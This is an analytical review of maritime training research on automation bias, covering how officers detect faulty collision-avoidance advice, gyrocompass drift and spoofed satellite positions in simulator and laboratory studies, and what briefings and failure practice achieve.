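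When the first suggestions matched their own plans, navigators tended to tolerate later ones that did not. One said he had his "buddy" with him. When an early suggestion clashed with the plan, navigators criticised the adviser sharply and soon disregarded it. Neither reaction is a good way to judge the next recommendation, because traffic changes during an encounter and a sound suggestion at six miles does not guarantee a sound one at two.

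This evidence comes from interviews and should carry limited weight. Aylward and colleagues planted no faults, the weather was perfect, and the encounters were so simple that the system's advice usually matched the officers' own judgment. Still, the interviews suggest that starting an exercise with bad advice may mostly teach officers to ignore the system. Bad advice after a run of good advice is a harder test.

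### Rejecting good advice also does harm

Officers who are taught to trust these systems less may also reject good recommendations. For a series of experiments in the United States, Christopher Wickens and colleagues built a simplified collision-avoidance game with an aid called Caskade, which recommends a turn to the left or right. In their first study, from 2020, the aid was right 87% of the time and students followed it 71% of the time. When they followed it, they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance they did when they didn't follow it.

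*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two further experiments with psychology students, who took part online from their own computers. In the first, 72 students worked through 40 encounters, 32 of which needed a turn. The aid made its recommendation 16 seconds into each encounter, and the student then had eight seconds to choose. In four of the 32 encounters that needed a turn, the aid recommended the wrong direction.

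The students followed correct turn advice 72% of the time and wrong advice 68% of the time, so they were barely telling the two apart. Taken together, those figures mean that they chose the better direction in at most 67% of the encounters:

(28 × 0.72 + 4 × 0.32) / 32 ≈ 0.67

A student who always followed the aid's advice would have scored 87.5%. The students' scepticism greatly harmed their results because nearly all the advice they rejected was correct. When they rejected a correct turn, the average passing distance was 32 pixels on the screen, compared with 61 when they accepted it.

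Training should teach officers to tell good advice from bad. An exercise that only counts how often they reject bad advice would reward someone who rejects everything. Accepting every recommendation would also be a mistake, because one wrong turn by a ship can do more harm than many good turns prevent.

The second experiment, with 56 students and an aid that was right on 75% of turns, was more encouraging on this point. Students followed correct advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 57% of the time. The harm from rejecting advice was less clear. Average passing distances were much the same whether students followed the aid or not, although the students who followed it more often did pass at greater distances overall.

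Another limitation of these experiments is that the wrong advice was often not very dangerous. The aid scored each turn on passing distance, deviation from course and compliance with the collision regulations, and a "wrong" turn was the one with the worse total score. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice passed at a greater distance than those who rejected it. The results are therefore good evidence that people are bad at telling right advice from wrong, but weak evidence of how they behave when following the advice would cause a collision.

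### Telling users what the aid considers

Pharmer and colleagues also tried two ways of helping students tell good advice from bad. The first was to explain the aid's criteria beforehand. In the 2020 study, students had disliked advice to turn left because they had learned that the regulations favour turning right and passing behind the other ship. The researchers rewrote the aid to take those regulations into account, and told the students that it would now recommend a left turn only when its criteria justified departing from them.

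Compliance with turn advice rose from 66% to 72%, and students followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. Both changes are improvements, but the comparison is between separate studies, and the researchers had changed the aid as well as the instructions. The paper is also inconsistent. It gives the 2020 figure for left-turn advice as 48% in one place and 63% in another, and the new figure of 61% is an improvement only on the first. It first reports that safety improved and later that it did not. Explaining the criteria probably helped, but it is hard to say by how much.

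The other method, tested in the second experiment, was to show half of the students a confidence rating beside each recommendation. The rating made no significant difference to compliance, trust or passing distance. Students followed wrong advice 61% of the time with the rating and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The aid's confidence ratings may partly explain why students missed faulty recommendations. On the hardest encounters, the aid was right about 59% of the time and displayed a confidence of 65 to 69%. On the easiest, it was always right and displayed 75 to 80%. A student who saw 67% on one screen and 77% on the next had little reason to guess that the first recommendation was not much more likely to be right than wrong, while the second was certain to be right. A scale that spread the ratings further apart might have worked better, though nobody has tried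 it in this task.

### What navigators say about trust and what they do

Officers' stated trust in a system is easy to collect, but it predicts their behaviour rather poorly, which makes it a weak test of whether training has worked. In the first of the two 2025 experiments, the correlation between a student's stated trust and how often that student followed the aid was 0.45, which leaves about 80% of the variation in compliance unexplained. In the second, the correlation was somewhat stronger, at 0.59 with confidence ratings and 0.67 without.

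Navigators can distrust their systems and still be slow to notice a fault. In a study at a British university, published in 2024, 75 final-year navigation cadets completed a questionnaire, and 82.5% of their answers expressed only slight trust in the systems they navigated by. In teams of five or six, the cadets then took a simulated 393-metre container ship past Land's End in patches of fog. The simulator shifted the satellite position 300 metres east every two minutes, a drift of about 5 knots. Cadets and moderately experienced navigators took eight minutes on average to notice, by which time the error was 1.2 kilometres. They could have seen the error at once by laying the radar picture over the chart.

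The researchers concluded that people who claim to be wary may still rely on a familiar display without thinking about it. The study also supports a second explanation, since some participants doubted the display but did not know how to check it. The cadets were also inexperienced (35% had never been to sea) and may have assumed that their instructor had set up the equipment correctly. But they were attending a cybersecurity workshop, so they had more reason than most watchkeepers to expect a trick.

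The Newcastle participants answered questions after the exercises. Among those who did the fire-alarm exercise first, the people who then missed the drifting heading reported little trust in autonomous systems. They also agreed strongly that alarms helped their awareness, although they had just failed to act on one.

Stated trust can also survive poor advice. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes a test of seven deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea, in a full-mission simulator in Norway. The students imagined they were supervising eight ships from a control centre. When the system asked for help, they went to the bridge and had as little as a minute before the ship needed to manoeuvre. The ECDIS already showed a suggested route.

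An experienced navigator had prepared the eight routes and made four of them deliberately poor, though none would have led to a collision. The students still rated the system at 60 out of 100 for accuracy and 58 for trustworthiness, though only 44 for relying on it in critical decisions. Two students saw nothing misleading in any of the suggestions. The study shows that people can think fairly well of a system that gives poor advice half the time, but Madsen and colleagues did not report how often the students followed the poor routes.

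### Whether experience protects

The British study included a few senior navigators, one of them a working marine pilot, and they did far better than the cadets. They spotted the false position almost instantly and took about 15 seconds to confirm it and tell the others. Within eight minutes they were fixing the position by hand from radar ranges and bearings and had set up parallel index lines, which show on the radar whether the ship is keeping her planned distance from a fixed object ashore.

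The experienced group had a practised check that happened to expose this fault. They had not started out more suspicious than the cadets. A third of them said that they strongly trusted their navigation systems, compared with an eighth of the cadets. They told the researchers that they would have missed a slower drift, or one that began while they were busy altering course. The group was also very small.

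Evidence from outside shipping suggests that experience partly protects people from following faulty recommendations. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

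Long service does not seem to make seafarers generally more sceptical. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, the Antwerp survey described earlier, found no clear difference in trust in the simulated assistant between people with a few months at sea and people with more than six years. Experience probably helps most when it has given an officer a habit that exposes the particular fault, but years of fault-free satellite navigation could just as easily have weakened that habit.

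### Explanations on the display

Designers hope to make bad advice easier to spot by having the system show its reasons. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships. Zhang and colleagues argue that operators who know what a system is doing, and what it will do next, are less likely to misunderstand it. They focus mainly on people supervising ships from the shore, but an officer on the bridge needs much the same information.

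A recommendation shown only as a line on the chart can easily mislead, as it did the Norwegian students. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the suggested route appeared to turn to port and pass ahead of both. The route actually passed behind the first ship before turning to port to leave more room for the second, but the students could not see this from the line. All seven asked for a way to run the situation forward and watch the result. The Chalmers navigators had such a function and valued it more than any other feature of the adviser.

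*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) went further and had the software compare its proposal with an alternative. The planner gives each possible manoeuvre penalties for factors such as collision risk, breaking the COLREGs and leaving the planned course, then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The explanation names the one factor on which the proposal beats the alternative by the widest margin.

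Suppose the system gives the proposed turn a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 4 for leaving the course, and gives a smaller turn penalties of 6 and 1. It recommends the proposed turn because the total is lower, 6 against 7. The explanation shown to the officer correctly mentions the greater passing distance but omits the longer detour. An explanation built this way always gives only the reasons for the recommendation. That keeps it short, but an officer checking whether the advice is wrong would also want to see the reasons against it.

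Jose and colleagues had four experienced officers try a system that explains a planner's proposed manoeuvres, using recorded traffic situations that the officers could pause and rewind. The officers liked the explanations and found them useful for understanding the planner, especially when several ships were nearby. But they thought the explanations added to their workload, and they were unsure whether they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. In one encounter, three of the four rejected the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to talk to the other ships first. Jose and colleagues did not measure performance, and they warn that the system's novelty may explain some of the officers' enthusiasm.

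The Antwerp survey leaves the same question open because its assistant was always correct. The assistant showed how much speed and rudder contributed to each decision, and respondents found the output easy to understand. Sánchez warns that in medicine a persuasive explanation can raise trust without making users any better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In the maritime and ship-handling experiments covered here, only confidence ratings were tested with deliberately wrong advice, and they did not help.

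Explanations have a more basic limit when the input is false. In the earlier example of the false 0.7-mile pass, an adviser using the Chalmers researchers' half-mile limit would explain that no turn was needed because the other ship would pass at a safe distance. The explanation would be clear and match the display, but it would be wrong and could not serve as a cross-check, because it would rest on the same false position as the recommendation.

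An explanation is more likely to help when the data are right but the advice is poor. In the earlier case of the 14-degree turn, an officer who read that the software had simply picked the smallest turn within its limit would have reason to question the advice, provided they knew the rule that the software had not applied.

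## What short briefings achieved in two seafarer experiments

Telling officers what to keep in mind before a watch is a cheaper way to help them catch faults than changing the display. Two simulator experiments with seafarers tested this approach, one with a short video and the other with a briefing. In both, the seafarers who received the video or briefing did better in the exercise that followed, but neither experiment shows how long the benefit lasts.

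### A turn that the heading display concealed

Jevon Chan and three colleagues at Newcastle University reported the first experiment in *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025). They tested 60 men: 20 junior officers, 10 senior officers and 30 cadets with at least 12 months at sea. Each man saw one of two five-minute videos and immediately afterwards kept a 30-minute watch alone in a bridge simulator. Fifteen officers and 15 cadets saw each video.

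The "behavioural" video was about situational awareness (knowing what is going on around the ship), automation bias and complacency. The "technical" video was about the autopilot, ECDIS and radar, and how each might be adapted for autonomous ships.

The simulated ship was a very large container vessel on autopilot, heading due west (270 degrees) at 18 knots. As in the earlier Newcastle experiment, the participants had quizzes and forms to complete. An alarm sounded every five minutes to imitate the noise of a real bridge. After 12.5 minutes, the gyrocompass began to drift by one degree a minute, a third of the rate in the earlier experiment.

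The autopilot again followed the false heading, so the ship turned slowly southward. At the end of the exercise it was heading about 253 degrees, while the main heading display still read 270.

Chan first described the experiment in his doctoral thesis, *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (2024), which lists the same clues as before from the magnetic compass, the clouds and other ships. A second gyrocompass was working normally. The satellite position was also correct, so the ECDIS showed the ship leaving its track, which it would not have done in a spoofing attack.

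A cross-track alarm, which warns that the ship has strayed from its planned line, sounded 12.5 minutes after the drift began. The ship's calculated position was then about 0.4 nautical miles south of the line, and about 0.8 miles south when the exercise ended. An officer could easily have corrected this in open water, but the alarm would have come far too late in a narrow channel.

### Fifteen against three

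In the behavioural group, 15 of the 30 participants recognised the fault, compared with three of 30 in the technical group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in a thousand such experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain because the groups were small, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percentage points.

The researchers did not publish every count in their text, but the percentages and statistical tests they report fit only one pattern by rank. (They appear to have swapped two of the percentages for reactions before the alarm, and the table assumes so.)

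| Video and rank | Recognised the fault | Did so before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, qualified officers | 10 of 15 | 6 |
| Behavioural, cadets | 5 of 15 | 2 |
| Technical, qualified officers | 3 of 15 | 1 |
| Technical, cadets | 0 of 15 | 0 |

Rank mattered as well as the video. Thirteen of the 30 officers recognised the fault, compared with five of the 30 cadets. Chan concludes that a seafarer gains more from the behavioural video than from being qualified, partly because the cadets who saw it did about as well as the officers who saw the technical one. But each of those groups had only 15 people, and five recognised the fault in one group and three in the other. These numbers are far too small to show that the two groups were equal, or that five minutes of video can replace years of experience on the bridge.

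Even the successful participants were slow. The fastest took 399 seconds, by which time the ship was nearly seven degrees off her heading, and the slowest took 1,005 seconds. Of the 60 participants, nine reacted before the cross-track alarm, nine reacted after it, and 42 never reacted.

The alarm worked much better on the behavioural group than on the technical group. By the counts in the table, seven of the 22 people in the behavioural group who had not yet reacted when it sounded then did so, compared with two of 29 in the technical group. According to Chan, those who saw the technical video had responded more than the others to two irrelevant alarms early in the watch, so they had not been ignoring alarms from the start. The cross-track alarm came 25 minutes into the exercise, exactly when the next of the five-minute alarms was due, so participants could easily have mistaken it for one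 of those.

The behavioural group was more likely both to look for evidence of a fault and to recognise the fault after looking. Nearly two-thirds of the group examined the radar and bridge controls after the drift began, compared with about a third of the technical group. Among those who looked, roughly three-quarters in the behavioural group recognised the fault, compared with fewer than a third in the technical group.

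### Awareness, workload and paperwork

Participants' answers after the exercise showed little sign that the behavioural video had made them more aware of their surroundings in general. The researchers asked each participant for the ship's speed and heading, the details of nearby vessels, the number of alarms and any faults they had noticed, and scored the answers out of nine. All four groups averaged more than five. People who had missed the fault scored slightly higher than people who had recognised it, though the difference was not statistically significant.

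The two accounts of the experiment differ on which group had better awareness. Chan and colleagues report that it was the group shown the behavioural video, while Chan's thesis reports that it was the group shown the technical one. Neither found a significant difference, so the discrepancy matters little. The questionnaire was probably the wrong tool anyway, because participants could answer several of its questions by remembering what the displays showed, whereas the task was to realise that one of those displays was wrong.

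Workload does not explain the result either. Participants who recognised the fault rated the watch about as demanding, hurried and frustrating as those who missed it did. The cadets who saw the behavioural video found the exercise more hurried and more physically demanding than some of the other groups did, but they still did better than the cadets who saw the technical video.

The amount of paperwork a participant completed did not predict success, unlike in the earlier Newcastle experiment. The people who completed the most and the least both missed the drift. Chan and colleagues write that the videos made no apparent difference to performance on the paperwork, but in his thesis Chan reports a significant difference between the four groups in how much they completed. Some people may therefore have watched the ship more closely by putting the forms aside. On a real bridge that would often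 be the right choice, but the recognition figures don't account for the paperwork left unfinished.

### A warning just before the test

The researchers say the behavioural video covers ways to counteract automation bias and avoid complacency, but the narration, which Chan reprints, gives almost none. The narrator defines the terms, predicts that faults will become rarer "but potentially more harmful", and describes complacency as "poorer detection of system malfunctions under automation". The narrator never tells viewers to compare the two gyrocompasses, look at the wake or check the heading at fixed intervals.

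So the video can hardly have worked by teaching a technique. It may have reminded seafarers of a risk they already knew how to guard against, or it may simply have led them to expect a fault in the next half hour. Seafarers who had just heard that people fail to notice malfunctions, and who were then watched on camera in a simulator, could make a good guess about the purpose of the exercise.

These two explanations lead to different predictions about a watch at sea three months later. An officer who had learned to doubt a steady display might still doubt it, while one who had only picked up a hint about the exercise would have no such hint to rely on. The Newcastle experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations because everyone watched a video immediately beforehand, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

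There was also no group without a video, so the gap could mean that the behavioural video helped, that the technical one did harm, or both. Harm is plausible because the technical narrator never mentioned that equipment can fail, and said that radar reports the ship's location "consistently and accurately". People who watched that video may have been less inclined to check once they were in the simulator.

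An earlier trial in Chan's thesis gives a rough idea of how seafarers perform without a video. In that trial, which probably includes the 28 participants described earlier, 15 of 50 seafarers (30%) noticed a gyrocompass drift. The overall rate in the 2025 experiment was also 30%, with 50% in the group shown the behavioural video and 10% in the group shown the technical one. If the earlier rate is used as a baseline, the behavioural video raised recognition by 20 percentage points and the technical video lowered it by 20. This comparison is only suggestive, because the earlier trial had a drift three times as fast, a shorter exercise and participants with a different mix of experience. Still, it is a reason not to attribute the whole 40-point gap to the behavioural video.

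It is also unclear whether the behavioural video made participants better at spotting faults or just more willing to report them. Every participant encountered the drift, so the experiment could not measure false alarms on a ship without a fault, and an officer who called the captain over every small discrepancy would have done well.

Priming could still be useful if shipowners used it deliberately. A master could remind the officer of the watch about false satellite positions an hour before the ship enters waters where other ships have reported them. The officer would not need to remember the reminder a month later. But most faults occur without notice, and officers would soon stop paying attention to a warning that they heard at the start of every watch and rarely needed.

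### Recognising a fault and diagnosing it

Chan and colleagues' experiment gives little support for their recommendation that future training focus less on knowledge of systems. The technical group did poorly, but the video it watched had very little to do with the fault. The narrator talked about how the autopilot, ECDIS and radar might help to run autonomous ships, and did not mention the gyrocompass.

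A relevant technical lesson would have covered which equipment depends on the gyrocompass, and how to check the gyrocompass against the second one and the magnetic compass. It could easily fit into five minutes and might have done better than either video, but nobody has yet tried it in this exercise.

That kind of knowledge matters most once an officer has realised that something is wrong. The Manawanui's team noticed a problem quickly but misdiagnosed it. At Newcastle, 21 people wrote the fault in the logbook and 18 called the captain, which was the researchers' test of recognition. Eight switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass. Three went on to ask the engine crew to test the steering gear, and the researchers counted only those three as having diagnosed the fault.

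That definition is demanding, because switching to the second gyrocompass corrects the heading and shows where the error lay. One could reasonably say that eight people found the fault and three completed the full procedure. By either measure, the behavioural video helped people recognise the drift much more than it helped them diagnose it. Of the 15 people who recognised the drift after watching the video, five switched compasses and two completed the procedure.

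All three people in the technical group who recognised the fault switched compasses, and one completed the procedure. Three people are too few to support any conclusion about the video, and as qualified officers they presumably knew about the second compass before the experiment. Their actions do show that an officer who is slow to suspect a fault may still know how to respond to it.

Participants in Chan's earlier trial also had to deal with a rudder that moved 7.5 degrees to starboard without an order. The heading display and radar showed the resulting turn correctly, and about nine in ten participants noticed it. Yet only ten of the 50 diagnosed the fault and followed the right safety procedure. Making people more suspicious would not have helped the other 35 or so who noticed the turn, because they already knew that something was wrong.

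### A false position in the Istanbul Strait

The second experiment used satellite spoofing and a comparison closer to normal practice. Kurt, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents*, had 61 certificated seafarers transit the Istanbul Strait in a full-mission simulator. One group received a cyber-attack awareness briefing and the control group received a routine one. At a set time during the passage, the researchers began sending each bridge a false satellite position.

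The researchers recorded brain activity through sensors on the scalp (EEG) and tracked where the participants looked. The group that received the cyber-awareness briefing showed higher vigilance on the EEG measure, and lower stress and workload. They reported being more suspicious and noticing unusual equipment behaviour more often. They relied less on the main electronic display and made more independent cross-checks. Their overall performance score was higher, and a larger proportion of them completed the passage safely.

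These measures differ a good deal in value. People who have just been briefed about cyber-attacks will predictably report feeling suspicious, and a calmer or more vigilant brain helps only if the officer looks in the right place. The eye-tracking result is better evidence, because an officer who looks away from the ECDIS at an independent source has a real chance of exposing a false position. Safe passage is the measure closest to what matters at sea, although a ship can get through a strait safely without anyone on the bridge understanding the fault.

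Kurt and colleagues summarize the performance result with a p-value below 0.001, which means chance is an unlikely explanation but does not directly give the size of the difference. If the two groups were about equal in size and the researchers used an ordinary comparison of averages, the briefed group scored at least roughly 0.9 standard deviations higher, so a typical member did better than about 80% of the control group. That is a large effect, though small experiments with such clear results tend to overestimate the effect. For EEG vigilance, where the p-value was 0.027, the same calculation gives a little under 0.6 standard deviations.

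The performance score combines several measures, so readers cannot tell from even a large difference how many people recognised the spoofing or how long they took. Those figures would help test an earlier estimate based on expert judgement. *Analysis of human reliability in detecting GPS spoofing on ECDIS*, by Kurt, Uflaz and colleagues, put the reliability of detection in congested waters at 0.674, or about two successes in three attempts. That looks optimistic beside the Newcastle results, but those involved gyrocompass drift, which is a different fault, and a strait has many more landmarks to check against than the open sea.

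The British exercise off Land's End had already shown cadets and experienced navigators a drifting satellite position when Kurt and colleagues described their Istanbul experiment as the first evidence from seafarers exposed to cyber-attacks in a simulator. The Istanbul experiment adds a control group, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a briefing from the difficulty of the task.

### What a delayed test would add

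In both experiments, seafarers who had recently heard about a risk from their equipment were more likely to look beyond the main display on their next simulated passage. This held for a faulty compass and a false satellite position, and for qualified officers as well as cadets. The Istanbul control group had a routine briefing, so it is less likely that the whole benefit came from the researchers accidentally reassuring a comparison group.

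Priming remains a problem in both experiments. A briefing on cyber-attacks followed by a cyber-attack is, if anything, a stronger hint than the Newcastle video. Neither experiment shows that officers keep the habit, or that they apply it to faults they haven't been told about, such as an advisory system misclassifying a trawler.

Chan and colleagues suggest repeating their test after an hour, a day or a week. A delay of a month or more would better match how officers use their training, since they may take a course ashore and join a ship weeks later. The researchers would need to randomly assign people to a behavioural lesson, a technical lesson that covers the fault, or no lesson, and bring them back for what looks like an ordinary navigation exercise. Some watches should contain no fault, to identify people who report problems that do not exist.

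If the benefit had vanished after a month, priming would be the likely explanation, though people might have learned the lesson and forgotten it. A short reminder just before some of the delayed watches would help distinguish both possibilities from a lesson that never worked. If the benefit lasted without a reminder, the case for including such lessons in officers' courses would be much stronger.

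The test would have to be larger than either experiment so far. If 30% of officers recognise the fault without a lesson and 50% do so a month after one, the researchers would need about 90 people in each group, three times as many as at Newcastle, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

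## Practising with automation failures

An instructor can warn officers that a bridge system may fail, as in the Newcastle video and the Istanbul briefing, or let the system fail while they are relying on it. Psychologists in Berlin have compared the two approaches. Although they used engineering students and a simulated spacecraft, which is very different from a ship's bridge, their experiments separate the effect of experiencing a failure from the effect of being warned about one.

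### A warning compared with a real miss

The students supervised a spacecraft cabin's air supply, which normally ran automatically. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, gave a diagnosis and listed the repair steps. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared. An officer using a collision-avoidance adviser also has other work to do and an aid that takes effort to check.

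For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students first practised finding and repairing faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid. The researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it did not respond to two of the ten. After each 20-minute practice unit, the experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults, so nobody could overlook the failures.

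In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to respond before the cabin reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in practice. These percentages are consistent with eight students out of ten and two out of eleven, which leaves two of the 23 unaccounted for. Even if both missing students' results narrowed the gap, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

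The students who had already experienced failures also checked more before the aid went wrong. While it reported no problems, they looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups performed similarly, with 22% of the warned students and 18% of those who had experienced failures in practice failing to respond. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the others had from practice. An officer who has only heard warnings may learn just as quickly from the first failure at sea, but if the ship is close to a reef, it may run aground before the officer notices the fault.

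### Practice with one failure does not carry over to another

On the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, and practice with silent failures made almost no difference. Students with and without that practice had been checking about 60% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis. Individual checking habits mattered much more. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, while those who followed it had checked 49%.

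In a 2006 study by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, described by Bahner and colleagues, an automated aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during practice. Those students later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they checked no more than the others while the aid was silent. In a 2008 paper based on 24 participants, the same three researchers again reported that practice with failures increased checking. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of those participants followed a wrong diagnosis, which would be five people. Five errors divided between two groups are too few to show whether the extra checking prevented any.

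An experiment published in 2016 added a week's delay between training and testing. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation, with an aid that always worked for some, gave wrong diagnoses for others and missed faults for the rest. In the three-hour test, they all faced both kinds of failure. People who had practised with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did, so practice limited to missed faults leaves out the more harmful kind of failure.

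Exercises in which the screen fails to show nearby fishing boats would probably get officers to look out of the window more often. They might not help an officer recognise when the automation recommends a turn too small for the other ship to notice.

This narrow effect has an advantage, because a general distrust would lead officers to reject good advice too, as Pharmer's students did. Bahner and colleagues point out that people can evidently learn that one function of a system is unreliable without distrusting the rest. They conclude that training should include failures of every automated function.

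Teaching people a system's typical errors can also backfire. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people the patterns in which a language model goes wrong, then tested how well they could anticipate its failures. Their predictions became more accurate for questions from ten subjects but less accurate for questions from four. An instructor could use the same measure by asking officers, before the automation's advice appears, whether the system is likely to handle the encounter badly.

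### What one wrong diagnosis changed

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) provide the best evidence that practice stops people from following wrong advice. They put 88 engineering students into four groups of 22, after checking that each student could find faults by hand. They told all the students that the diagnostic aid was reliable but not perfect and that they should always cross-check it. For two of the groups, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Every group then received a run of correct diagnoses, either five in half an hour or 20 in two hours, followed by a wrong one.

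| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but nearly all of it comes from the students tested after half an hour. Among those tested after two hours, three students in one group and two in the other made the error. Reichenbach and colleagues argue that the protection lasted, mainly because students who had met an early failure checked more. Over the two hours, these students looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. This is encouraging, but so few people in either two-hour group made the error that the experiment can't show whether the extra checking was still preventing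 mistakes by then.

The students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking as their trust returned. An instructor who judged the exercise by asking students about their trust would have wrongly concluded that its effect had worn off.

Parasuraman and Manzey were much more pessimistic in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also published in 2010, where they wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey co-wrote both papers, and they can be reconciled. An early failure made the error less common, but two of the 44 students who experienced one still followed the wrong diagnosis. Every student had also been told to cross-check, yet a fifth of those who received only that instruction followed the bad advice.

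Reichenbach and colleagues also asked the 11 students who made the error what they had seen. Six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had looked at all of them, but four of the five could not recall them correctly moments later. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the flow was far below normal. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it.

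People can fail to look, explain the evidence away, or look without taking in what they see. An officer could log a radar range every 15 minutes and not notice that it no longer matched the distance on the chart. Exercises should probably make officers write down the difference between the two distances, because they can keep taking ranges long after they have stopped comparing them with the chart.

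Students in a laboratory may behave differently from professionals, but professionals clearly make the same kind of error. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The pilots made better decisions when the aids were right, but did worse than with no aid when the aids were wrong, mostly because they followed the recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The experiment did not test whether practice with failures would have helped.

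### Rare at sea, frequent on the course

In the Berlin experiments a fault occurred every six or seven minutes, which would mean more than 30 in a four-hour watch. Real bridge equipment can work for months without a dangerous failure. Failures are therefore much more frequent in training than at sea, and trainers can't solve this problem by choosing different scenarios.

People are more likely to miss things that are rarely there. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later concluded that people had become more willing to answer that no tool was there, not less able to see one. Very reliable automation has a comparable effect on its users. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and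 the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error.

Researchers are therefore especially interested in the first failure after a long run of correct operation. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) examined this first failure for two kinds of error, and linked wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. An instructor gets few chances to observe an officer's response to a first failure, because the officer is alert for the rest of the exercise, as Bahner's warned students were by their second silent failure. In later failures, the instructor sees how well an alert officer copes.

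A course cannot reproduce how rarely dangerous faults occur at sea. If, for illustration, one watch in 1,000 contained such a fault, an officer standing two watches a day would take about 500 days to meet one. Any course that includes faults must therefore make them far more common than they really are, and this will also affect what officers learn.

Suppose an officer becomes suspicious in 90% of watches that contain a fault and in 5% of those that don't. On a course where half of the exercises contain a fault, about 95% of the officer's suspicions are correct:

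(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

At sea, with the same eyes and the same judgement, fewer than 2% are correct:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

Officers will wrongly suspect a fault about 50 times for each one they find, and those who leave the course expecting their suspicions to be right may well stop checking. Fifty unnecessary checks in 1,000 watches are a trivial burden if each is a radar range or a glance at the magnetic compass, but not if each means a large turn or calling the captain out of bed. Exercises should therefore teach a quick instrument check as the usual response to doubt, and officers should practise finding that nothing is wrong.

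Putting a fault in every exercise gives officers plenty of practice and feedback, but they start each run expecting one, which they would not do on an ordinary watch. Very rare faults are more realistic, but most officers would finish the course having met one or none. A variable schedule falls between the two. Some exercises contain no fault, some contain one and a few contain more, so officers cannot predict when the next will occur.

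The laboratory evidence favours some version of the variable schedule. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that several remedies for missing rare targets failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people willing to report targets during the long stretches when there were few. Bahner and colleagues note that complacency develops particularly with consistently reliable systems, which is a reason to keep exercises unpredictable. However, none of these experiments compared the three schedules on a ship's bridge, where officers keep watch for hours rather than searching a picture for seconds.

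### When a familiar emergency arrives in another form

Airlines have much more experience of rehearsing failures than shipping companies do, but rehearsal has not always helped. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release about an experiment by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams, cites several fatal crashes in which pilots did not apply skills they had learned in training.

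In an experiment published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots three emergencies that airlines practise regularly. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as presented in training and at times and in circumstances that training had not led them to expect. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots.

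The likely reason is that standard checks are predictable. A pilot who knows beforehand that an engine will fail on take-off gets good practice in responding, but almost none in recognising the failure or choosing between responses. The experiment is limited because the researchers did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised, and because they tested the pilots' existing training without comparing it with anything better.

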